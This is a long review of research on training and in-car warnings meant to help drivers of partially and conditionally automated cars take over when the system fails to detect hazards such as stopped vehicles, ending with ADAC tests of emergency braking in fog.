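People may not drive the way their answers about dashcam clips suggest, so DeGuzman tested both kinds of training in a driving simulator and added a group with no training (*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, 2024). Everyone drove with a monitoring system that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road and had a secondary task meant to distract them.

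When there was no sign of trouble on the road, drivers with responsibility training made fewer glances of 3 seconds or longer at the secondary task than drivers who had learned the system's limits or drivers with no training. At 75 mph, a driver would reach the broken-down car behind the delivery van in 3 seconds. Drivers who had learned the limits took over more slowly than both other groups.

So a list of limits did not help these drivers take over sooner, and may have done harm. One possible reason is that, before acting, they compared the scene with what they had learned. The Tsukuba researchers gave the same explanation for a similar delay on their test track. Responsibility training did not produce faster takeovers than no training either, but it did improve where drivers looked.

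This is the most direct comparison of naming blind spots with telling people to pay attention, but the two approaches overlap. The responsibility video in the online study also described specific failures and showed what happens to a driver who misses them. In the simulator, responsibility training brought extra benefits in events it had covered, where drivers spent more of their time looking at the cues that something was about to happen. The general message alone would not explain those extra benefits.

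The results are therefore evidence against long lists of limits more than against telling drivers what their car cannot detect. A video of a distracted driver hitting a stopped car, followed by an attentive driver braking for it, would show both a blind spot and the driver's responsibility. The Tsukuba team likewise found that teaching drivers a few typical situations prepared them better than teaching them a complete set.

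Training can cover the driver's responsibility as well as the system's limits. DeGuzman cites a simulator study by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who added material on the driver's role to training that already covered the limits. Drivers with the fuller training used adaptive cruise control more of the time than those who had learned only the basics, so the added material may offset some of the discouraging effect of a list of limits.

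In the 2024 experiment, the driver monitoring system's reminders to look at the road did not make training redundant, because the responsibility group still made fewer long glances. But all the groups had the system, so the experiment can't show whether training would help more or less without it.

### The last words of a video, or a practice takeover

A small change of emphasis in an introductory video may have no effect on how people drive. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, showed 134 people a video about a conditional automation system. It explained the driver's role at each level of automation and what this system could and could not do. For half of them, the video ended with a reminder to keep checking the road and be ready to take over, and for the other half it ended with the future benefits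 of more advanced automation, which the researchers hoped would inflate their expectations.

All participants practised the same easy takeover, then made three simulated motorway drives at 65 mph while copying numbers into a tablet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they watched the road or took over. But both groups had watched the video and heard about the limits, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the main part of the video helped.

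A study by Souders and colleagues casts doubt on the German experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers crashed more often after an introduction that promoted trust in the automation than after one that lowered it. Souders and colleagues point out that the low-trust group had also rehearsed a critical takeover resembling the later test, while the high-trust group had practised on an empty road. The rehearsal, rather than the wording, may therefore explain some of the difference in crashes. When Souders and colleagues gave everyone the same practice, they found no difference in behaviour between the groups, although the two videos they showed were also much more alike than Körber's introductions.

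One of their three drives ended with a broken-down vehicle hidden behind a bus. The car sounded an alert and then a takeover request, leaving drivers 8 seconds to respond, and only one of roughly 130 crashed. The briefed drivers in Volvo's study, who got no alert, crashed far more often.

Over the three drives, participants kept a greater margin from the hazard and steered and braked less sharply. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell by about a fifth with each drive. Practice seems to have made them better at taking over but less watchful between takeovers. But everyone met the three events in the same order and the last was the mildest, which may explain part of the improvement.

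### Crashing in training

Trainees can also learn by going through dangerous events until they stop crashing. Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this with a system that resists the steering wheel, or briefly takes over the steering, when a driver starts to change lanes into another vehicle. The 42 drivers came to a simulator once a week for four weeks and met the same four kinds of hazard each time:

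| Day | Conditions | Crashes in 168 hazardous lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No assistance | 77 |
| 2 | Assistance, after reading the manual | 26 |
| 3 | Assistance, after intensive practical training | 8 |
| 4 | Assistance, after more practical training | 0 |

The system itself could explain the drop between the first two days. The system stayed the same after that, so the fall from 26 crashes to none must have come from the drivers. No group repeated the drives without training, so the drivers may simply have learned to expect the four hazards.

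Drivers' trust fell sharply after the second day, when they first used the system in dangerous situations. Reading the manual had not prepared them for what the system would do. Further practice restored their trust on the third day without a return of the crashes, and by the fourth day their ratings had become more alike.

This system helps a driver who is already steering, so the results do not apply directly to a car that fails to respond to a stopped vehicle and gives no warning. But they do suggest that people can learn from simulator crashes what would be far too dangerous to learn by trial and error on the road.

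### How practice could work

Practice could teach drivers to recognise scenes in which they have to act. Ebadi cites research by Ivancic and Hesketh (2000) on error training, in which learners make mistakes and then correct them. This training improved performance in driving tests that matched the training situations. A trainee who fails to click at a construction zone sees that scene end badly, and may remember it more easily than a sentence about stationary objects.

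Another possibility is that practice lowers what drivers expect of the car, which is how telling them about its limits is supposed to help. The evidence is mixed. Both Toronto videos reduced trust in situations where the car might fail. But in Massachusetts, drivers who had practised trusted the automation more than the control group did at the end of the session, yet took over almost four times as often. They may have learned where to distrust the car without losing confidence in it elsewhere.

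Drivers might also become faster by rehearsing the movement. Such rehearsal cannot explain the Massachusetts result, because the trainees had only clicked a mouse. Physical practice probably matters more for unfamiliar actions, such as overriding a car that brakes for no reason, than for pressing the brake pedal. In Volvo's experiments, the drivers who crashed knew how to brake but did not realise they had to.

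### False confidence and forgotten lessons

Drivers who learn where a car's system fails may relax everywhere else. After watching the limits video, two newcomers in Toronto told DeGuzman that they would feel more comfortable doing other things when the system should work, and one compared this to having a "green light". Nine of the 62 participants (15 percent), some from each group, said they would do distracting things more after the training, while 31 percent said they would do them less.

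Interactive practice may reduce this risk. DeGuzman cites an experiment by Krampell and colleagues (2020) that combined a manual with videos and simulator exercises. Participants trained this way were less likely to overestimate their own knowledge than those who had only read the manual. They also said they would be more inclined to take over when necessary, but the researchers did not test whether they actually took over.

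Drivers may also neglect hazards that the training left out. The Massachusetts test could not detect this, because every hazard in it was of a type the trainees had practised. In the Toronto simulator, training helped more in the events it had covered, which suggests that some of the learning was specific to the examples. A program meant to prevent crashes with stopped vehicles should therefore include a stopped vehicle, preferably one revealed when another vehicle changes lanes, and not rely on drivers to generalise from a construction zone.

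Fading is the least studied of these problems, since most of the tests followed soon after the training:

| Training | When the test took place | What participants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Computer practice (Ebadi and Roberts) | Immediately afterwards | Take over in a simulator |
| Limits and responsibility videos (DeGuzman and Donmez) | Same session, then 4 to 9 weeks later | Say what they would do |
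| Introductory videos (Souders and colleagues) | Same 2.5-hour session | Take over in a simulator |
| Practice with hazards (Muslim and Itoh) | Same day, on each training day | Avoid a crash in a simulator |

Only one of these studies tested people after a delay, and that test involved no driving. The Tsukuba team did retest drivers in a simulator after two months, but the car alerted them each time. Ebadi acknowledges that the Massachusetts drivers may have done so well partly because their training was recent. They also met a hazard in seven of ten scenarios, which would have kept reminding them of the training.

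Drivers get few reminders of their system's limits in everyday driving. Of the 25 participants at the Toronto follow-up who had used driver assistance since the first session, only three had run into one of its limits. Drivers may forget what they practised if the situation never comes up, like the owners who forgot what their manuals said. Repeating the program every few months might prevent this and would take only about three minutes each time, but these experiments did not test refreshers.

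Training also has to reach people who, like George McGee, don't read manuals. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), an AAA Foundation project by Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, examined whether drivers engage with training, but not whether it works. Ebadi and Roberts suggest offering their program at dealerships and driving schools, or in the car itself, where a carmaker could require it before drivers first switch on the automation.

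## Warnings and explanations given during the drive

A message during the drive could remind the driver of a limit when it matters, even months after they have forgotten the manual. But something has to trigger the message, and a car cannot warn about a stopped vehicle it has not detected. On Volvo's test track, nobody crashed after a takeover request, but there the research team knew where the object was.

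It can still announce conditions in which it often misses things. SocietyByte's *Autonomous driving* (2021), an article by two members of a Swiss research project called AdVitam, sorts the limits listed in manuals for Level 2 cars into six groups. For most of them, a car could register the problem without detecting any particular object:

| Kind of limit | How a car could register it |
|---|---|
| Bad weather, poor light | Camera image, wipers, clock |
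| Junctions, narrow or hilly roads | Map |
| Worn lane markings, work zones | Camera image, map |
| Blocked sensor, trailer | Self-test, trailer socket |
| Other road users | Only by detecting them |
| Temporary obstacles | Only by detecting them, or from another vehicle's report |

A broken-down car belongs in the last row, so a warning about it would have to come from one of the other rows or from outside the car.

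### A printed list and a live app

In *The Effect of Instructions and Context-Related Information about Limitations*, the AdVitam team (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of disclosure on 80 people, who spent an hour in a driving simulator with conditional automation. Half of them first read printed material about the limits of automated cars. Half had an app that showed information about the road and its surroundings during the drive. Some drivers had both, some had one and some had neither.

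The drivers spent most of the time doing 90-second memory tasks on a tablet, some visual and some spoken. The app shared the tablet's screen with the task, according to *The effect of instructions context-related information about car limitations* (2020), which describes the student project behind the experiment. This put the information where the drivers were already looking.

In *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023), the car issued one takeover request in each of five 12-minute blocks. The causes were a slope, the lane markings, a rock, rain and a deer. After each takeover, drivers rated their awareness of the situation and said what they thought had caused the request.

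Meteier and colleagues report "encouraging results" for awareness and takeover performance when drivers had both the printed material and the app. According to SocietyByte, people who had read about the limits were more aware of their surroundings in critical situations, while the app's usefulness depended on whether the side task was visual or auditory. Neither the paper's abstract nor SocietyByte reports that the printed material or the app improved takeovers on its own.

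The experiment compared groups of 40 drivers, so it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the printed material only if the effect was at least 0.63 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting whether the material and the app strengthened each other, it would have needed an effect twice as large. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate improvement in takeover from either the material or the app.

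The awareness result has the same weakness as the self-ratings in the Massachusetts training study, because drivers do not know what they have overlooked. Asking drivers what caused the takeover request is a better check. But those who have just read that steep slopes and heavy rain can make the automation fail can answer more easily, even if they were not watching the road.

The project later combined the app with lights on the dashboard and a vibrating seat, and tested the whole system on 35 drivers. Those who got information about their surroundings identified potential problems better and trusted the car more. They did not take over better, but the sample was small.

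All five events in the main experiment came with a takeover request, so the experiment did not test whether the app could help without one. In that case, the app might have helped with the slope and the rain, which a car can sense in advance. It could have helped with the rock only if the car had detected it. The app suits conditional automation better than partial automation, because drivers using partial automation must watch the road and should not be reading a tablet.

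### A voice that explains the request

Researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan did include a silent failure. They wanted the car's own requests to teach drivers its limits, so that the drivers would manage on the day when a request failed to come. They published a first experiment with 20 drivers, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Driver’s Comprehension of ADS’s System Limitations*, and a larger one with 45, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

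The simulated car drove itself at 80 km/h but could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog with less than 40 metres of visibility. Every driver read both thresholds in a manual at the start, among other limits that never came up, such as icy roads. In the larger experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the drivers to three groups of 15, which differed in what the car's voice said:

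- The first group heard only "Take over!", said twice.
- The second group heard the trigger as well, for example "Sharp curve, take over!"
- The third group heard the trigger and later an explanation. It came 5 seconds after they had switched the automation back on, when they were no longer busy, and included the threshold.

The drivers then did 13 short drives, eight of them with a takeover request. Many combined fog with a curve, so drivers who heard only "Take over!" had to work out which of the two had caused the request. In the fourteenth drive, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather and made no request. The automation switched off at its limit, and the car would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later unless the driver took over.

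| | "Take over!" only | Trigger named | Trigger named and explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on the limits, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Crashed | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Telling drivers what triggered a takeover request taught them a good deal about the system but hardly changed what they did when the car failed to issue one. Only the group that also heard the explanations usually took back control without being asked.

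The first group's median score was 9 out of 13, which is poor for people who had read the manual that day. For each of the 13 situations they had just been through, they had to say whether the car could drive itself. The right answer was "no" in eight of them, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 8.

The evidence that the explanation helped is stronger against the first group than against drivers who heard only the trigger. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as the 7 crashes to 1 in the first comparison would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 6 to 1 in the second about 8 percent of the time. Drivers who heard the explanation also had a clear advantage in takeover time over the first group, but a doubtful one over the trigger-only group. The smaller experiment had no trigger-only group. Five of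 its 10 drivers crashed without the extra information and one of 10 with it. That difference was not statistically significant, but the informed drivers did take over significantly earlier.

Across all 45 drivers, those who scored higher on the test tended to take over earlier. The correlation was 0.35, so test scores accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in the order in which drivers took over. Matsuo and colleagues warn that this does not prove that knowledge led drivers to take over earlier, since skill or trust could explain both the higher scores and the earlier takeovers.

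They also describe the educational effect as sustained, but they tested it in the same two-hour session, after drivers in the third group had heard the explanation about curves four times. Nobody has shown that drivers would remember it a month later. The interface is meant to make remembering unnecessary, because the car would explain again after each new request.

Explaining a takeover request works only for limits the car can recognise. A car that ignores stopped vehicles at high speed never requests a takeover for one, so there is no request to explain. A carmaker could instead use the driver's own intervention as the trigger. If a driver brakes hard while the cruise control is holding its speed, and the camera confirms at closer range that a vehicle was standing in the lane, the car could explain afterwards that it would not have slowed down. The owners who complained to NHTSA about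 having to brake for stopped traffic would have heard this after their first scare. None of these experiments tested such a message, and it would come too late for anyone whose first encounter ended in a crash.

Matsuo and colleagues cite two experiments published in 2018. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians" or a plain instruction to take over. Körber and colleagues explained each takeover request 14 seconds after giving it. Their drivers felt that they understood the system better, but the researchers did not test whether they did.

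### Showing what the car has registered

A car could continuously display what its sensors have found instead of giving only occasional messages. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) gave drivers in a simulator a graphic that showed how the gap and the closing speed to the vehicle ahead were changing. Sometimes the situation required more braking than the cruise control could provide. Drivers with the graphic braked faster and more consistently in these events, and none of them crashed.

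In those events, the sensors had detected the vehicle ahead, and the only failure was insufficient braking. When the software has discarded a stationary vehicle, a display that accurately showed what the software registered would show an empty lane. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera data contained no vehicle for a full second while the Elantra stood in plain view. A driver who saw a car on the road but not on the display would know that something was wrong. But the driver would have to compare the display with the road, and a driver who has already seen the car should simply brake.

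*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol that a simulated car showed when its automation was uncertain, while drivers were busy with other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a larger margin before a collision than those who did not. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet trusted it more.

A symbol like this helps when the software's confidence is low, but silent failures can also happen when its confidence is high. Software that has confidently classed a stopped car as roadside clutter will not show the symbol. The higher trust could then become a problem, because drivers who have learned that the symbol precedes trouble may relax when it is absent.

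### Asking drivers to watch before asking them to act

Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a warning that was given whether or not a hazard was present. Twelve seconds before a car with conditional automation reached a zebra crossing, it prompted the driver to monitor the road. Seven seconds later, it issued a takeover request, but only if pedestrians were crossing. Forty-one people drove with both this system and an ordinary one that gave only the takeover request, 5 seconds before a potential collision.

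Drivers looked up after the monitoring request, then responded faster to the takeover request and kept a larger margin from the pedestrians. They also found the two-stage system less demanding and trusted it more. Some of the benefit must come from the extra 7 seconds of warning, but the method is meant to provide that time. A crossing is on the map, so the car can give the first warning before its sensors detect anyone.

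The same approach would suit a mapped work zone or a reported breakdown. It suits partial automation less well, because asking drivers to watch the road at certain places implies that they may look away elsewhere.

### A rule that needs no detection

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. The car always measures its own speed, so a fixed rule could use that speed to trigger a message without data from the radar or camera. To write such rules, the carmaker would first test where the system is weak, then define each weakness using signals the car already has.

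For Ford's limit, the car might show "Brake for stopped vehicles yourself" when the cruise control is on and the speed rises above 65 mph. The message should disappear only when the speed falls below, say, 60 mph, so that it doesn't keep coming and going for a driver who hovers around 65. The wording follows the Tsukuba finding that drivers respond sooner when told what they must do than when told what might go wrong with the system.

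On a motorway, this message would be on for most of the journey, and a message that is always there soon becomes part of the dashboard. A narrower rule appears less often but covers fewer of the stopped vehicles. If a rule produces n messages an hour, covers a share s of the stopped vehicles, and a driver meets one every M hours, the number of messages for each stopped vehicle it covers is

n × M / s

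Suppose again that a driver meets a stopped vehicle in the lane once every 200 hours. Suppose also that each message with nothing behind it makes the driver half a percent less likely to look up at the next one. All the figures in this table are invented to show how the trade-off works:

| When the message appears | Messages per hour | Stopped vehicles covered | Messages per vehicle covered | Chance that the driver still looks up |
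|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed rises above 65 mph | 4 | 100% | 800 | 2% |
| The same, but only in the dark | 1 | 40% | 500 | 8% |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane above 65 mph | 10 | 30% | 6,667 | about 0% |
| Someone has reported a stopped vehicle ahead | 0.05 | 50% | 20 | 90% |

Ford's emergency braking is less dependable at night, but limiting the messages to darkness improves the ratio of hazards to messages only a little because it also excludes many of the hazards. In this example, a live report from another vehicle or a traffic service does far better because it concerns the hazard itself, though it cannot help with a car that has only just broken down.

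The lane-change rule is the most appealing because it targets the cut-out specifically. On Volvo's track, the vehicle ahead began to leave the lane one second before the object was fully visible. A chime at the same point would give the driver behind the delivery van about 1.9 seconds instead of 0.9, enough for most surprised drivers who are looking at the road. But vehicles ahead often change lanes, almost always without revealing an obstacle. A rule could require more, such as an abrupt swerve at high speed with no exit nearby, which would be much rarer and a better sign of an obstacle. However, the van's driver might change lanes early and gently, which wouldn't trigger the chime.

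### What messages cost

Drivers ignore alerts that seldom matter, as George McGee did before his crash. About a minute before it, he received a condition-based warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The warning was correct, but he kept his foot on the pedal.

Messages also take time and attention. A driver who reads a line of text for 2 seconds at 75 mph travels 67 metres without seeing the road. Speech leaves the eyes free, and Matsuo and colleagues chose it partly because earlier research had found faster reactions to spoken or tactile requests than to visual ones. Their spoken trigger took 4 seconds, in which a car at 75 mph covers 134 metres. A message of that length is fine when a curve is 10 seconds away, but too slow for a cut-out. The extra speech did not measurably increase the drivers' workload, though they had no other task.

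Carmakers could add these warnings to alerts the car already gives, which would avoid interrupting drivers more often. If the last chime that the San Antonio driver silenced with a brief glance had come with the words "At this speed, your car will not brake for stopped vehicles", he would have had a reason to look for longer. The warning would reach drivers when they had stopped watching the road. Drivers who keep their eyes on the road but expect the car to act, like those who crashed on Volvo's track, would not get it.

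Warning drivers of some weak conditions may also lead them to assume that all is well when no warning comes. The Nara drivers had received eight correct requests before the one that failed, and almost half of those who had heard only "Take over!" then crashed. A carmaker that starts to announce weak conditions would have to cover most of them or explain that the list is incomplete.

Warning drivers at all in such cases is also open to objection, because software that can establish that the car is travelling too fast for its sensors can also lower the set speed or keep the system from switching on. The NTSB asked Ford for tighter limits on speed, which work even if the driver ignores them. Drivers would lose some convenience, and a car that slows down unexpectedly in fast traffic creates a risk of its own. But a message alone is hard to defend when the limit is as simple as a speed threshold.

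### What six cars did in fog and rain

Carmakers do not always use even the information their cars already have. In 2026 the ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, tested the automatic emergency braking, though not the partial automation, of six cars in an indoor weather hall. According to Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?*, the cars drove at 30 km/h towards a crossing pedestrian dummy and towards a stationary vehicle with its rear lights on, in fog, rain and changing light:

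| Car | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | Radar and camera | 92% |
| Nio EL6 | Radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner) | 88% |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras | 78% |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo camera | 77% |
| VW T-Roc | Radar and camera | 65% |
| BYD Seal | | 38% |

None of the cars handled every situation. In dense fog, most neither recognised the pedestrian nor reacted to the stationary vehicle. The Mercedes did both, but in lighter fog with rain it began to brake for the pedestrian and then stopped braking. The Hungarian car site Vezess reports that the Mercedes also braked for an obstacle that did not exist.

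The Subaru announced that visibility was too poor and switched the system off in a controlled way, which the ADAC called exemplary. The BYD barely reacted to obstacles in heavy rain and dense fog, and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Its dashboard showed that the system was on, so a driver had no reason to doubt that it was working.

Interia reports that the Tesla warned the driver in every scenario, even when it did not avoid the collision. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes* is slightly more cautious, saying that in the harder cases the car recognised the obstacle or gave a warning but did not brake. A warning about an obstacle is more useful than a general notice because it calls for immediate action, but the car must first detect the obstacle. For its notice, the Subaru only had to register that its cameras could not see far enough.

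The ADAC wants carmakers to tell drivers clearly as soon as an assistance system becomes unavailable. In fog, the most useful response to such a warning is to slow down. Visibility in the densest fog is less than 20 metres, according to Kurier. A driver who sees an obstacle 20 metres away has 1.9 seconds to start braking hard at 30 km/h, but only 0.6 seconds at 50 km/h, which is too short even for an attentive driver.

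Few buyers could find out beforehand how a car behaves in bad weather. Interia reported that Euro NCAP planned to take such weather into account from 2026, but using manufacturers' data rather than its own tests.

Fog is an easy case for a warning because the driver and the camera both lose sight of the road. On 27 October 2026, the ADAC published test results for a harder case, pedestrians in reflective clothing, also using six current cars. Such clothing makes pedestrians easier for people to see in the dark, but the emergency braking reacted to them too late or not at all, according to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026). The club's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), mentions reflective work clothes and children's clothing.

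A system that checks only whether the camera has a clear view would find nothing wrong on such a night. Reflective vests, which people put on when they get out of a broken-down car, can make them harder for the car to detect, but most drivers would expect the opposite. A carmaker could warn about this limit only by describing it in advance or by showing a general message whenever it is dark.
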